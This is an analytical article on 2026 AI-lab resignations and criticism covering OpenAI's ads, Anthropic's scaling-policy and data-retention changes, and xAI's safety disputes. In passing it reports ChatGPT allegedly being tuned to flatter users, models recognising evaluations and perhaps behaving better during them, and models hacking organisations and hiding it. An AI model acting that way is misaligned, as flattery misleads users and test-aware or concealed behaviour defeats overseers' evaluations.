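Hitzig's main precedent is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. OpenAI's position differs somewhat because it also sells subscriptions and services to businesses, so it should be less dependent on advertisers than Facebook was. But The Decoder expected a stock market listing to add to the pressure for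 fast growth.

Hitzig suspected that the erosion had already begun. She wrote that OpenAI reportedly optimized ChatGPT for daily active users, "likely" by making it more flattering. As testimony, this is the weakest part of her essay, because she relied on press reports and her own inference despite having worked there for two years. Confidentiality rules may have kept her from saying more. The withdrawn GPT-4o update supports her only in part. It shows that optimizing for approval can produce flattery, but a thumbs-up only measures whether a user liked an answer, which is different from whether they return the next day.

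She also rejected the idea that OpenAI had to choose between ads and a product only the rich could afford, and offered three alternatives:

- Businesses that use AI to replace valuable human work could pay a surcharge to subsidize free access for everyone else, much as US telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- OpenAI could keep ads but give an independent board, including representatives of users, binding power over which conversational data advertisers may benefit from.
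- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health records.

The surcharge would be hard for one company to adopt alone, since its business customers could move to a cheaper rival. The telecom fund avoids that problem because the law makes every carrier contribute. A binding board fits her diagnosis best, because it would take the decision away from the people with the incentive. One of her partial models is Meta's Oversight Board, and she acknowledged that critics doubt how well it has worked.

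### OpenAI's advertising rules and how they changed

Two years before the ads arrived, Altman had called advertising a "last resort", according to Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. By January 2026 OpenAI presented it as a way of giving more people access to powerful AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles:

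1. Advertising supports the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.
2. Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are separate and clearly labelled.
3. Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
4. Users can turn off personalization, delete their ad data, and pay for a version without ads.
5. OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

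The company added narrower rules for the test, which covered adults in the US on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) excludes ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. OpenAI also reserves the right to expand as safeguards mature and to add new formats. A day after the launch, the media entrepreneur John Battelle complained in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) that the pledges left the company a great deal of room to change course.

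OpenAI used some of that room within three months. In April it changed its advertising policy so that "medical, legal, and financial advice contexts are no longer categorically blocked". Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* identified the change by comparing the policy page with an archived copy. A spokesperson said the company was being more precise, and that ads would appear only in limited cases, such as general questions about diet or budgeting. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had changed the rules four times since March. The company's February announcement still excluded ads near health, mental health and politics, so a user who read only that would have had an outdated idea of where ads could appear.

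At least one change was in users' favor. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI was choosing ads from the current conversation and using past chats or memories only if users opted in. In February, OpenAI had said it also matched ads to past chats. But in October, Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* still described personalization as on unless users switched it off, so the default may differ between users or countries.

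That month 404 Media tested the system by buying ads. Advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI would show their ads to matching users, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей*. A list needed more than 25,000 matches before an advertiser could target it. OpenAI said it usually deletes the files within a day and does not tell advertisers who matched.

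This does not break OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data, because the personal details go from the advertiser to OpenAI. The minimum size is also consistent with its earlier pledge to prevent very narrow targeting. But the practice does not fit easily with a remark by Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI advertising executive, who told an industry event in October that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what they are asking about. The Insider also reported that ads, which had usually appeared below an answer, had begun to appear beside generated images too.

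OpenAI's ad business meanwhile grew very fast, reaching a pace of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after launch, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, OpenAI was offering ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also testing agents sponsored by businesses and looking for "more native ways" for companies to interact with users. The more an ad resembles part of the conversation, the harder it will be for OpenAI to keep ads clearly separate from answers.

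Eight months of changes offer limited support for Hitzig's forecast. OpenAI loosened several of its initial restrictions as the business expanded, but it had described them as rules for a test, and the five principles remain its official policy. The reports about contact lists and sensitive topics concern who sees an ad and where. They are not evidence that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers, which would be a far more serious breach.

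The promise not to optimize for time spent is the closest to Hitzig's concern and the hardest for an outsider to check. OpenAI could keep it and still tune ChatGPT to bring people back every day. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company in October 2026, alleging among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust. The allegation is unproven, but a court could order OpenAI to produce records showing which measures its staff tried to raise when they trained the model.

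## Three resignations from Anthropic in 2026

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026, the same day Hitzig left OpenAI. Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a thread on X, and in November Shaya Zarkesh, who had left that summer, published an open letter to his former colleagues. All three criticized a company that has long presented itself as more careful than OpenAI.

People who complained about OpenAI's missing compute or its single week of tests were accusing the company of neglecting safety for the sake of something else. Anthropic, however, can argue that moving fast serves safety, because if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world may be better off with a careful company in the lead. A critic of Anthropic therefore has to show either that commercial pressure overrode safety concerns in a particular case or that this reasoning is wrong.

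### Whose pressure Sharma meant

Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since early 2025. He had studied why AI models flatter their users, built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). He was the only one of the three whose job was safety, as Coxon and Zarkesh worked on making models more capable.

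News coverage focused on his remark that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but reporters disagreed about who "we" were. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) took the word to mean the safety team, while Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* took it to mean employees in general.

The full text, which Sharma reposted on his newsletter as *Why I Left Anthropic* under the name mrinank, supports Landymore's account. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organization and in society at large. His remark about pressure refers to the organization.

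Sharma's complaint was broader and milder than the claim that AI labs put products ahead of safety. He said that people at Anthropic, himself included, find it hard to live up to their values, but he did not explain whether the pressure came from customers, investors, rivals or the staff's own ambition. If he had meant his own team, the natural reading would be that executives or product managers pressured the people responsible for safety, which is very close to that claim.

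Other reports added details that were not in Sharma's letter. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* listed sycophancy among the crises he feared, but the letter mentions it only as a subject he had studied. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* noted that he left days after the launch of the model Claude Opus 4.6, and cited unnamed "industry observers" who thought a push to ship fast might have compromised safety protocols. Sharma mentioned no specific model, deadline or decision. He praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions, and wrote that he hoped to study poetry.

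In a footnote to the remark about pressure, he wrote that he had discussed the subject in more detail in two internal documents, which confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing. One is titled "Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability", which suggests that he thought the company's accountability needed strengthening. Anthropic could publish the documents or let him do so. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt a strain between the company's values and its conduct, but without the documents it doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic had not commented when Business Today published its article.

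### Coxon's thread

Coxon posted seven messages on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Pacific time. Nolan dated them to Monday, but the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) both gave Tuesday, and the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) gave 8 September. The Los Angeles Times reported that a colleague replied within minutes. Stanciuc dated the reply to the following day, probably because it was already Wednesday in Europe.

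Coxon was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his, though he still held shares in OpenAI. The blogger paddo wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that some critics put his time at Anthropic at six weeks.

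He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. A newcomer can learn within four months how his colleagues justify their work, since they presumably talk about it all the time, but that is a short time to see how a company behaves when a launch date and a safety test conflict.

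The rest of the thread was mostly about what AI companies are entitled to decide. Coxon called the plan to race towards superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's chat system, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (2026). He argued that anyone who wants to rush alignment work should first be far more certain that no safer path exists. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought doing so might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

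The day after the thread, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process". His thread had 169 million views by 13 September, on paddo's count, but he made no first-hand allegation that Anthropic has put a product ahead of safety. He was warning about what it would do under pressure, and he judged racing irresponsible even if every test takes place on time.

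Press summaries blurred the difference between what Coxon had seen and what he believed. Huamani reported him as saying that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, which a reader could easily mistake for something he had witnessed. Stanciuc was more careful, writing that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

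He did report one first-hand observation relevant to safety evaluations, telling Axios that models now recognize when someone is testing them and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterwards. If so, giving testers more weeks would only partly solve the problem, and a company could run every evaluation it promised and still learn less than it needs to. But even a lab with perfect priorities would face this technical difficulty.

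### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Two Anthropic team leaders answered Coxon in public within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him adding that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Nolan reported that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

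| Coxon's claim | What his colleagues wrote | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Both agreed that developers think AI could cause extinction | Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, to 2036, and Coxon's deadline is about 2030 |
| Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel locked in a race | Marks wrote that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors | Which of the two motives matters more, and at which company |
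| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger believed that Anthropic "is trying its best" | Whether a company's best is good enough to justify continuing |
| A company under pressure to race will cut corners | In the posts that Axios and Nolan quote, neither man names a launch, test or safeguard that suffered | Whether it has happened |

The second row matters most for the claim. Marks still worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, when he named commercial pressure as a reason AI companies continue despite the danger. He had little to gain by inventing that. But he was describing the industry and explaining why companies build powerful AI at all, and a company can do so for commercial reasons while still giving its safety teams everything they ask for.

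Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan, so outsiders have good reason to believe his admission that it has none. The admission doesn't show that Anthropic gave the work too few people or too little compute, since some problems stay unsolved however much a company spends on them. It does make Coxon's word "gamble" look reasonable, because it means the company is working towards a technology that it does not know how to make safe.

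Hubinger's 10 percent estimate adds less information than the headlines suggested, because researchers without access to Anthropic's unreleased models had already given a similar one. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about humans losing control.

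Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about current AI, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found the thread a plausible first-hand view of the thinking inside two leading labs, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Their access makes Coxon and his colleagues good witnesses to what people at Anthropic believe, but it helps them much less in predicting the end of the world.

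### How Anthropic answered Coxon

Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. The statement does not answer Coxon's argument, because he had not claimed that other companies had stronger safeguards. Huamani reported that the company had also said, shortly before Coxon resigned, that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

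Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," in an interview that paddo quotes. The day before, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he shared Coxon's concerns about AI that improves itself and about the Hugging Face attack. They disagreed on the remedy, as Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

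paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was too harsh, at least in hindsight. By late November even Zarkesh, who doubts that Anthropic's existence has been good for the world, credited the company with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". His examples were that it had brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. But paddo was right about where the two men disagreed. Amodei accepted that AI could be catastrophic and still did not think that Anthropic should stop.

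### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026. He published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November and updated it on 1 December. He wrote that he quit partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

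He believed the company was founded on a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. But he came to be disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

Zarkesh said the company's strategy went through three stages. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He cites no documents for these stages, and he can't have witnessed the beginning because he arrived more than three years after the company's founding. He does cite two policy changes as examples of safety rules giving way to competition, and outsiders can check both.

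### The promise to pause

One of Zarkesh's examples is that Anthropic removed a commitment from its original Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had committed to pausing capabilities progress if it was about to build a model that needed safeguards it did not yet have. It would stay paused until it had them, whatever other companies were doing.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as the removal of a core safety commitment.

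The two versions differ only when the safeguards are inadequate, and the difference is greatest when Anthropic also lacks a significant lead.

| Are the safeguards adequate? | Does Anthropic have a significant lead? | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Continue | Continue |
| No | Yes | Pause | A pause remains possible |
| No | No | Pause | No commitment to pause |

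The last row matters most because a company in a close race will usually be in that position, and that is where it would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause. Someone must also judge what counts as a "significant" lead, and a company that wanted to continue could always find a rival close behind.

The new condition makes sense if one accepts the argument for staying ahead. Suppose that Anthropic and a less careful rival are level, and Anthropic stops for six months. The rival takes the lead, and the dangerous technology arrives at about the same time but under the rival's control. If Anthropic is a year ahead, it can stop for six months and still be first. On this reasoning, a pause by one company is useful only if its lead is longer than the pause, and otherwise the companies have to stop together. Anthropic has been consistent about this. After dropping its own promise, it called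 for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes as a proposal for an industry-wide slowdown.

But if other developers copied the condition, at most one company at a time would have to pause, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race, none would have to. The 2023 promise, by contrast, would have required every lab that made it to stop when its own safeguards fell short.

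A promise to pause is also most useful if the company makes it before it faces pressure to continue. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could foresee that stopping alone would hurt its business. If it drops the promise once that happens, outsiders have less reason to rely on its remaining promises, even if its new reasoning is sound.

Anthropic's rule, as Semafor described it, applies whenever Anthropic is not far enough ahead of its competitors. The competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework is narrower, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

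This is a documented case of one of the four versions of the charge, that a company weakened its own rules. Anthropic did so openly, by publishing a new version, and nobody has shown that it broke the old promise while that promise was in force. Under the new rules, Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, as it did with some of its work later in 2026.

Sharma did not connect his resignation to Version 3.0 in his letter, although that version took effect fifteen days after his last day and he had been writing internally about accountability.

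### The rule on customers' data

Zarkesh's other example is zero data retention, under which an AI company does not keep its business customers' prompts or the model's responses. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would end this for its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and keep all customer data for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of cyberattack. Retention helps safety because an attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless, and a company that has deleted them cannot piece them together.

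Anthropic acknowledged in advance that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It chose safety over revenue in June despite those risks, which is some of the better evidence in its favour.

On Monday 23 November Anthropic began introducing a replacement, which it calls enterprise frontier safeguards. Customers must still keep their data for 30 days, but they may now keep it on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it detects any, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open the data that triggered the alert.

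The data still exists for 30 days and the software still checks it, but Anthropic gave up the ability to read it. Zarkesh called this a reversal of the June decision, which is a little too strong. The loss of access matters most when the customer is the attacker, because the customer receives the alert and decides what to do about the transcripts, and an attacker has the most reason to hide them. Anthropic would know that its software had raised an alarm, but would have to act without seeing what caused it.

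Anthropic was probably already working on the change when OpenAI, its competitor, announced a system that detects misuse without retaining customers' data. OpenAI made the announcement on Wednesday 19 August, and reports of Anthropic's plan appeared the next day, which makes the change look like a response to competition. However, CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* quotes an unnamed source as saying that the change had been in the works for months, and that Anthropic was developing it with more than 100 customers, including Salesforce. A source close to the company might want to play down OpenAI's influence, but a company could hardly organize a project with 100 customers in a day.

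That detail shows that Anthropic did not copy OpenAI in a panic, but it also confirms that customers helped shape the weaker rule. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that customers had disliked the original rule from the start, even though Anthropic did not apply it to the latest version of its Opus model.

The data rule is a clearer example of commercial pressure than the withdrawn promise to pause, though the latter may look more alarming. Anthropic can defend dropping the pause by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. It is harder to argue that letting a bank keep its prompts hidden from Anthropic makes the world safer. The company could reply that customers would otherwise move to OpenAI, and that it needs their money to stay at the frontier, but by that reasoning almost any concession to a customer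 would count as a safety measure.

### When staying ahead makes sense

The argument that a careful lab should compete assumes that someone will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not that lab takes part. It assumes that whoever leads will have a large influence on how dangerous the AI is, through their own precautions and the example they set for other companies and governments. It also assumes that the careful lab really is more careful than its rivals, and that it can lead only by developing its models about as fast as they do.

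There is a cost to set against this, because one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry. A simple calculation shows how the two compare. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful lab leads, *r* the risk if a rival leads, and *p* the chance that the careful lab will lead if it competes. Let *d* be the extra risk, whoever leads, that comes from the faster race. If the lab stays out, the risk is *r*. If it competes, the risk is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r* + *d*. Competing is therefore safer only when

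*p*(*r* − *a*) > *d*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 10 percent if the careful lab leads and 20 percent if a rival does, and that the careful lab has an even chance of leading if it competes. Competing then lowers the risk from 20 percent to 15, before counting any risk added by a faster race. If the faster race adds 2 percentage points, competing still reduces the risk overall, but if it adds 6, competing increases the risk, even though the lab is safer than its rivals and its staff mean well.

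The gain also shrinks quickly if the rivals are safer than the lab thinks. If a rival in the lead would mean a 12 percent risk instead of 20, competing lowers the risk by only 1 point. If competing also adds 2 points of risk, it does more harm than good. The gain is also smaller if the careful lab becomes less careful. If compromises raise its own risk from 10 percent to 16, and the rivals' risk is 20 percent, the gain from competing falls to 2 points.

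A lab that gives up safeguards to stay ahead becomes more like its rivals, and being safer than them was its reason for wanting the lead. Each concession may look worthwhile compared with losing the lead, but a lab that judges them one at a time could end up ahead and no safer than the company it was trying to beat.

The formula simplifies the real situation, and nobody can measure the quantities in it. A lab can influence its rivals without leading, and it can slow down a little without leaving the race. Zarkesh acknowledged that a competitive position from which Anthropic can influence the industry has real value.

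### Zarkesh's objection

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has made the race considerably faster. He gives three ways in which it did so:

- It pushed the frontier forward itself.
- It helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the answers of Anthropic's (a technique called distillation).
- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

All of these are plausible, but he does not estimate how much slower the others would have been without Anthropic. Working out *d* requires that figure, which may be impossible to find. He also argues that the company's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation.

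His more original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, when it estimates *r*, the danger of a rival in the lead. The worse they look, the stronger its case for competing. Zarkesh saw the same incentive in individuals. People who have built their lives around doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and a less cynical view of competitors makes that possibility harder to dismiss. He wrote that he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

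Coxon had described something similar to Axios in September, saying that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" could help justify pushing ahead. He and Zarkesh worked in different parts of the company, which makes the observation more credible, though Zarkesh wrote later and may have read the interview.

This objection is serious because it applies even if everyone at Anthropic is honest and intelligent. It gives outsiders a reason to discount the company's opinion of its rivals, though that opinion could be biased and still be right. Anthropic has some grounds to distrust OpenAI, which narrowed a commitment to test fine-tuned models and seems not to have delivered most of the compute it promised. Zarkesh's change of mind also followed hundreds of conversations, many with employees of other labs, who have their own reasons to think well of their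 employers.

Zarkesh wants Anthropic to help the labs agree on a way to slow down, and does not conclude that it should close. He thinks distrust could make it refuse to help. His example is OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses. These figures measure how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so they fall as pretraining improves. Labs guard them closely because they reveal how fast a company is progressing. If every lab published them, the labs could presumably agree on how quickly the figures may fall, and check one another.

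He called OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He acknowledged that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, because later training and safety filters change the model's behaviour a great deal. He also acknowledged that OpenAI may favour the measure because it would suit the company's competitive position. Tests of capability and alignment shared by all the labs, he said, would measure danger more directly but be harder to carry out.

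Anthropic does not seem to have answered the letter in public. Its response to proposals of this kind would be more informative than a statement about its values. A single refusal would prove little, because Zarkesh is right that there are reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism. It would be more telling if Anthropic rejected every proposal that might cause it to lose its lead and never suggested such a proposal itself.

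## Departures from xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Most researchers who have criticized a frontier lab by name when leaving it worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Three former xAI employees have been blunter than anyone from those two companies in accusing their lab of putting products ahead of safety, but two did so anonymously and the third is suing. Two safety researchers who left Google DeepMind in 2026 warned about the whole industry without accusing Google. No researcher leaving Meta seems to have publicly accused the company of putting products first under their own name, though a post that drew little attention would be easy to miss.

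### The anonymous accounts of xAI

Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that by 11 February 2026 Elon Musk's xAI had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers in a few weeks, and that half of its founding team was gone. Two days later, the technology site The Verge published accounts from former employees in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One of them said that safety was "a dead org at xAI".

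A second source said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company," in either the image model or the chatbot, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The same source claimed that Musk was actively "trying to make the model more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. The first source also described colleagues who had become disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

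"Zero safety" can't be literally true of xAI's whole history. Norman Mu, who led a safety team there and left early in 2026, wrote on X that it had been his "great privilege" to lead the team through the company's first official Risk Management Framework and first model cards. Both accounts could be right if the team did that work in 2025 and its members then left. Comparing the number of safety staff in September 2025 and February 2026 would do much to settle this.

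Musk replied on X that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", which does not answer the safety complaint. He told staff on 11 February that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He also divided the company into four areas: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, the video product Imagine, and Macrohard, a software company run by AI agents. Safety is not one of the four, but xAI could have placed safety staff in each. The remark about velocity is better evidence because Musk made the recording public himself, but although it shows that he valued speed, it does not show which safeguards he gave up.

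The Verge's sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. That is a fair reason, but anonymity weakens their claim considerably. A reader can't tell whether either of them worked on safety, whether they compared notes before talking to the reporter, or whether Musk had pushed them out. Their claim about his motives would be much stronger if they had sat in meetings with him than if they had heard it secondhand. The Washington Post's sources on GPT-4o were also anonymous, but they described a single week of testing and OpenAI confirmed it. The quoted remarks about xAI contain no date or decision that the company could confirm or deny.

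Former xAI staff who spoke under their own names mostly gave reasons other than safety for leaving. Vahid Kazemi wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing "and it's boring", and others left to start companies. Jimmy Ba, one of the two departing co-founders, had led research and safety, and he thanked Musk when he left. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) nonetheless included xAI among the companies whose departing staff were "raising red flags about safety risks", but it reported only one thing about the co-founders, that they had quit within 24 hours of each other.

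### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The named accusation against xAI comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in April 2024, when the company had about thirty employees, and moved to its safety team full-time in July 2025. Ba, his supervisor, fired him that September. Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight to persuade a jury, sets out his allegations. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately respond to questions.

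| Date | What Kim alleges | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | He complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety had too few resources | Messages, staffing and computing budgets |
| About July 2025 | He proposed stronger tests for biological risk, and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions | His proposal and the tests xAI then ran |
| About July 2025 | Ba resisted guardrails for the coming release of Grok 4 | Launch reviews and colleagues' testimony |
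| About August 2025 | Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid tests that EU law required, and Musk had to intervene | What xAI told European officials |
| 15 September 2025 | Ba fired him in the week he was due to present his findings to company leaders | Personnel records and the accounts of people who were told why |

Kim also quotes Ba as saying "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim claims that Ba indicated, in connection with Grok Code 1, that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. That is almost exactly what the departing researchers allege, and Ba was the executive who ran safety. But the remark about Grok Code 1 is Kim's paraphrase, and Kim also says Musk stepped in, so someone above Ba did object.

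Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba defied him, whereas The Verge's second source, who was anonymous, blamed Musk. Kim reported to Musk directly in his first months and briefed him three days before the firing, so he had some basis for his view. But Ba had left xAI by the time of the lawsuit, which made him a convenient person to blame.

The complaint is not entirely consistent on this point either. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X and embraced the name "MechaHitler". Kim's lawyers attribute the episode to Ba's failure to heed warnings, but then trace it to clumsy instructions meant to correct a bias in the model, and mention Musk's goal of making Grok reject whatever he considered "woke". xAI blamed bad code. Neither explanation involves a rushed launch. Musk announced Grok 4's release the next day, which is more relevant to the charge, although outsiders don't know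 what xAI checked before going ahead.

Kim has a lot to gain from winning. He is asking for punitive damages and alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. He filed three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity would hurt most. The week before he filed, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about catastrophic risks from AI, had announced him as its president. By Kim's account, Hendrycks joined the firing meeting by phone and argued against the decision. Hendrycks can testify to what Ba said on the call, but he is no longer a disinterested witness because he co-founded the center.

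The documents would be better evidence than either man's account. Kim claims that he sent a written report on racial discrimination in Grok to xAI's legal department in August 2025, and says the department's head at the time, Lily Lim, was among the people who heard his findings. If the report exists, a court can order xAI to produce it. It would show that he raised the problem before he lost his job, but not that this was the reason.

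xAI's lawyers may also point to Kim's farewell post of 3 October 2025, which LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces in part. It opens cheerfully ("September was my last month at xAI!") and praises the tools his group built to speed up Grok's development. Anyone who read only those lines would never guess that the company had fired him. People who need another job, or who are still talking to a lawyer, tend to be polite. By the same token, the friendly farewells from Ba and Mu are weak evidence that they had no complaints.

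### Grok's sexual images

Outsiders can check one part of the anonymous accounts against what Grok did. Around the start of 2026, people used it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent, which spread widely on X. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) described a "global uproar". Some of the women are suing, and a federal judge in California refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling did not decide whether xAI is liable.

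The images are good evidence that the image model's safeguards were badly inadequate, since requests to undress a real person are among the easiest to foresee. They are weaker evidence of why the safeguards were inadequate. Kim had been gone for months and could not have witnessed the decisions. If the anonymous source was right about Musk, xAI left safeguards out because its owner objected to them on principle, rather than to meet a launch date. The two motives are hard to distinguish in practice, because some customers want a chatbot with few restrictions.

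### Hinton and the researchers who left Google DeepMind

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023. He posted the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly." Even so, people still cite his exit as a protest against the company. He did tell the New York Times that Microsoft's new chatbot had drawn Google into a race to deploy the same kind of technology, but he did not allege that Google had dropped any safety work because of the race.

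Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, who both worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, announced their departures within a week of Coxon's thread in September 2026. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) covered both exits. Engels had moved to METR three weeks before his post. He wrote that he had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), he left because he considered recursive self-improvement dangerous while nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. He cited reports of AI models hacking organizations and hiding what they did, which he saw more as warning signs than as major threats in themselves.

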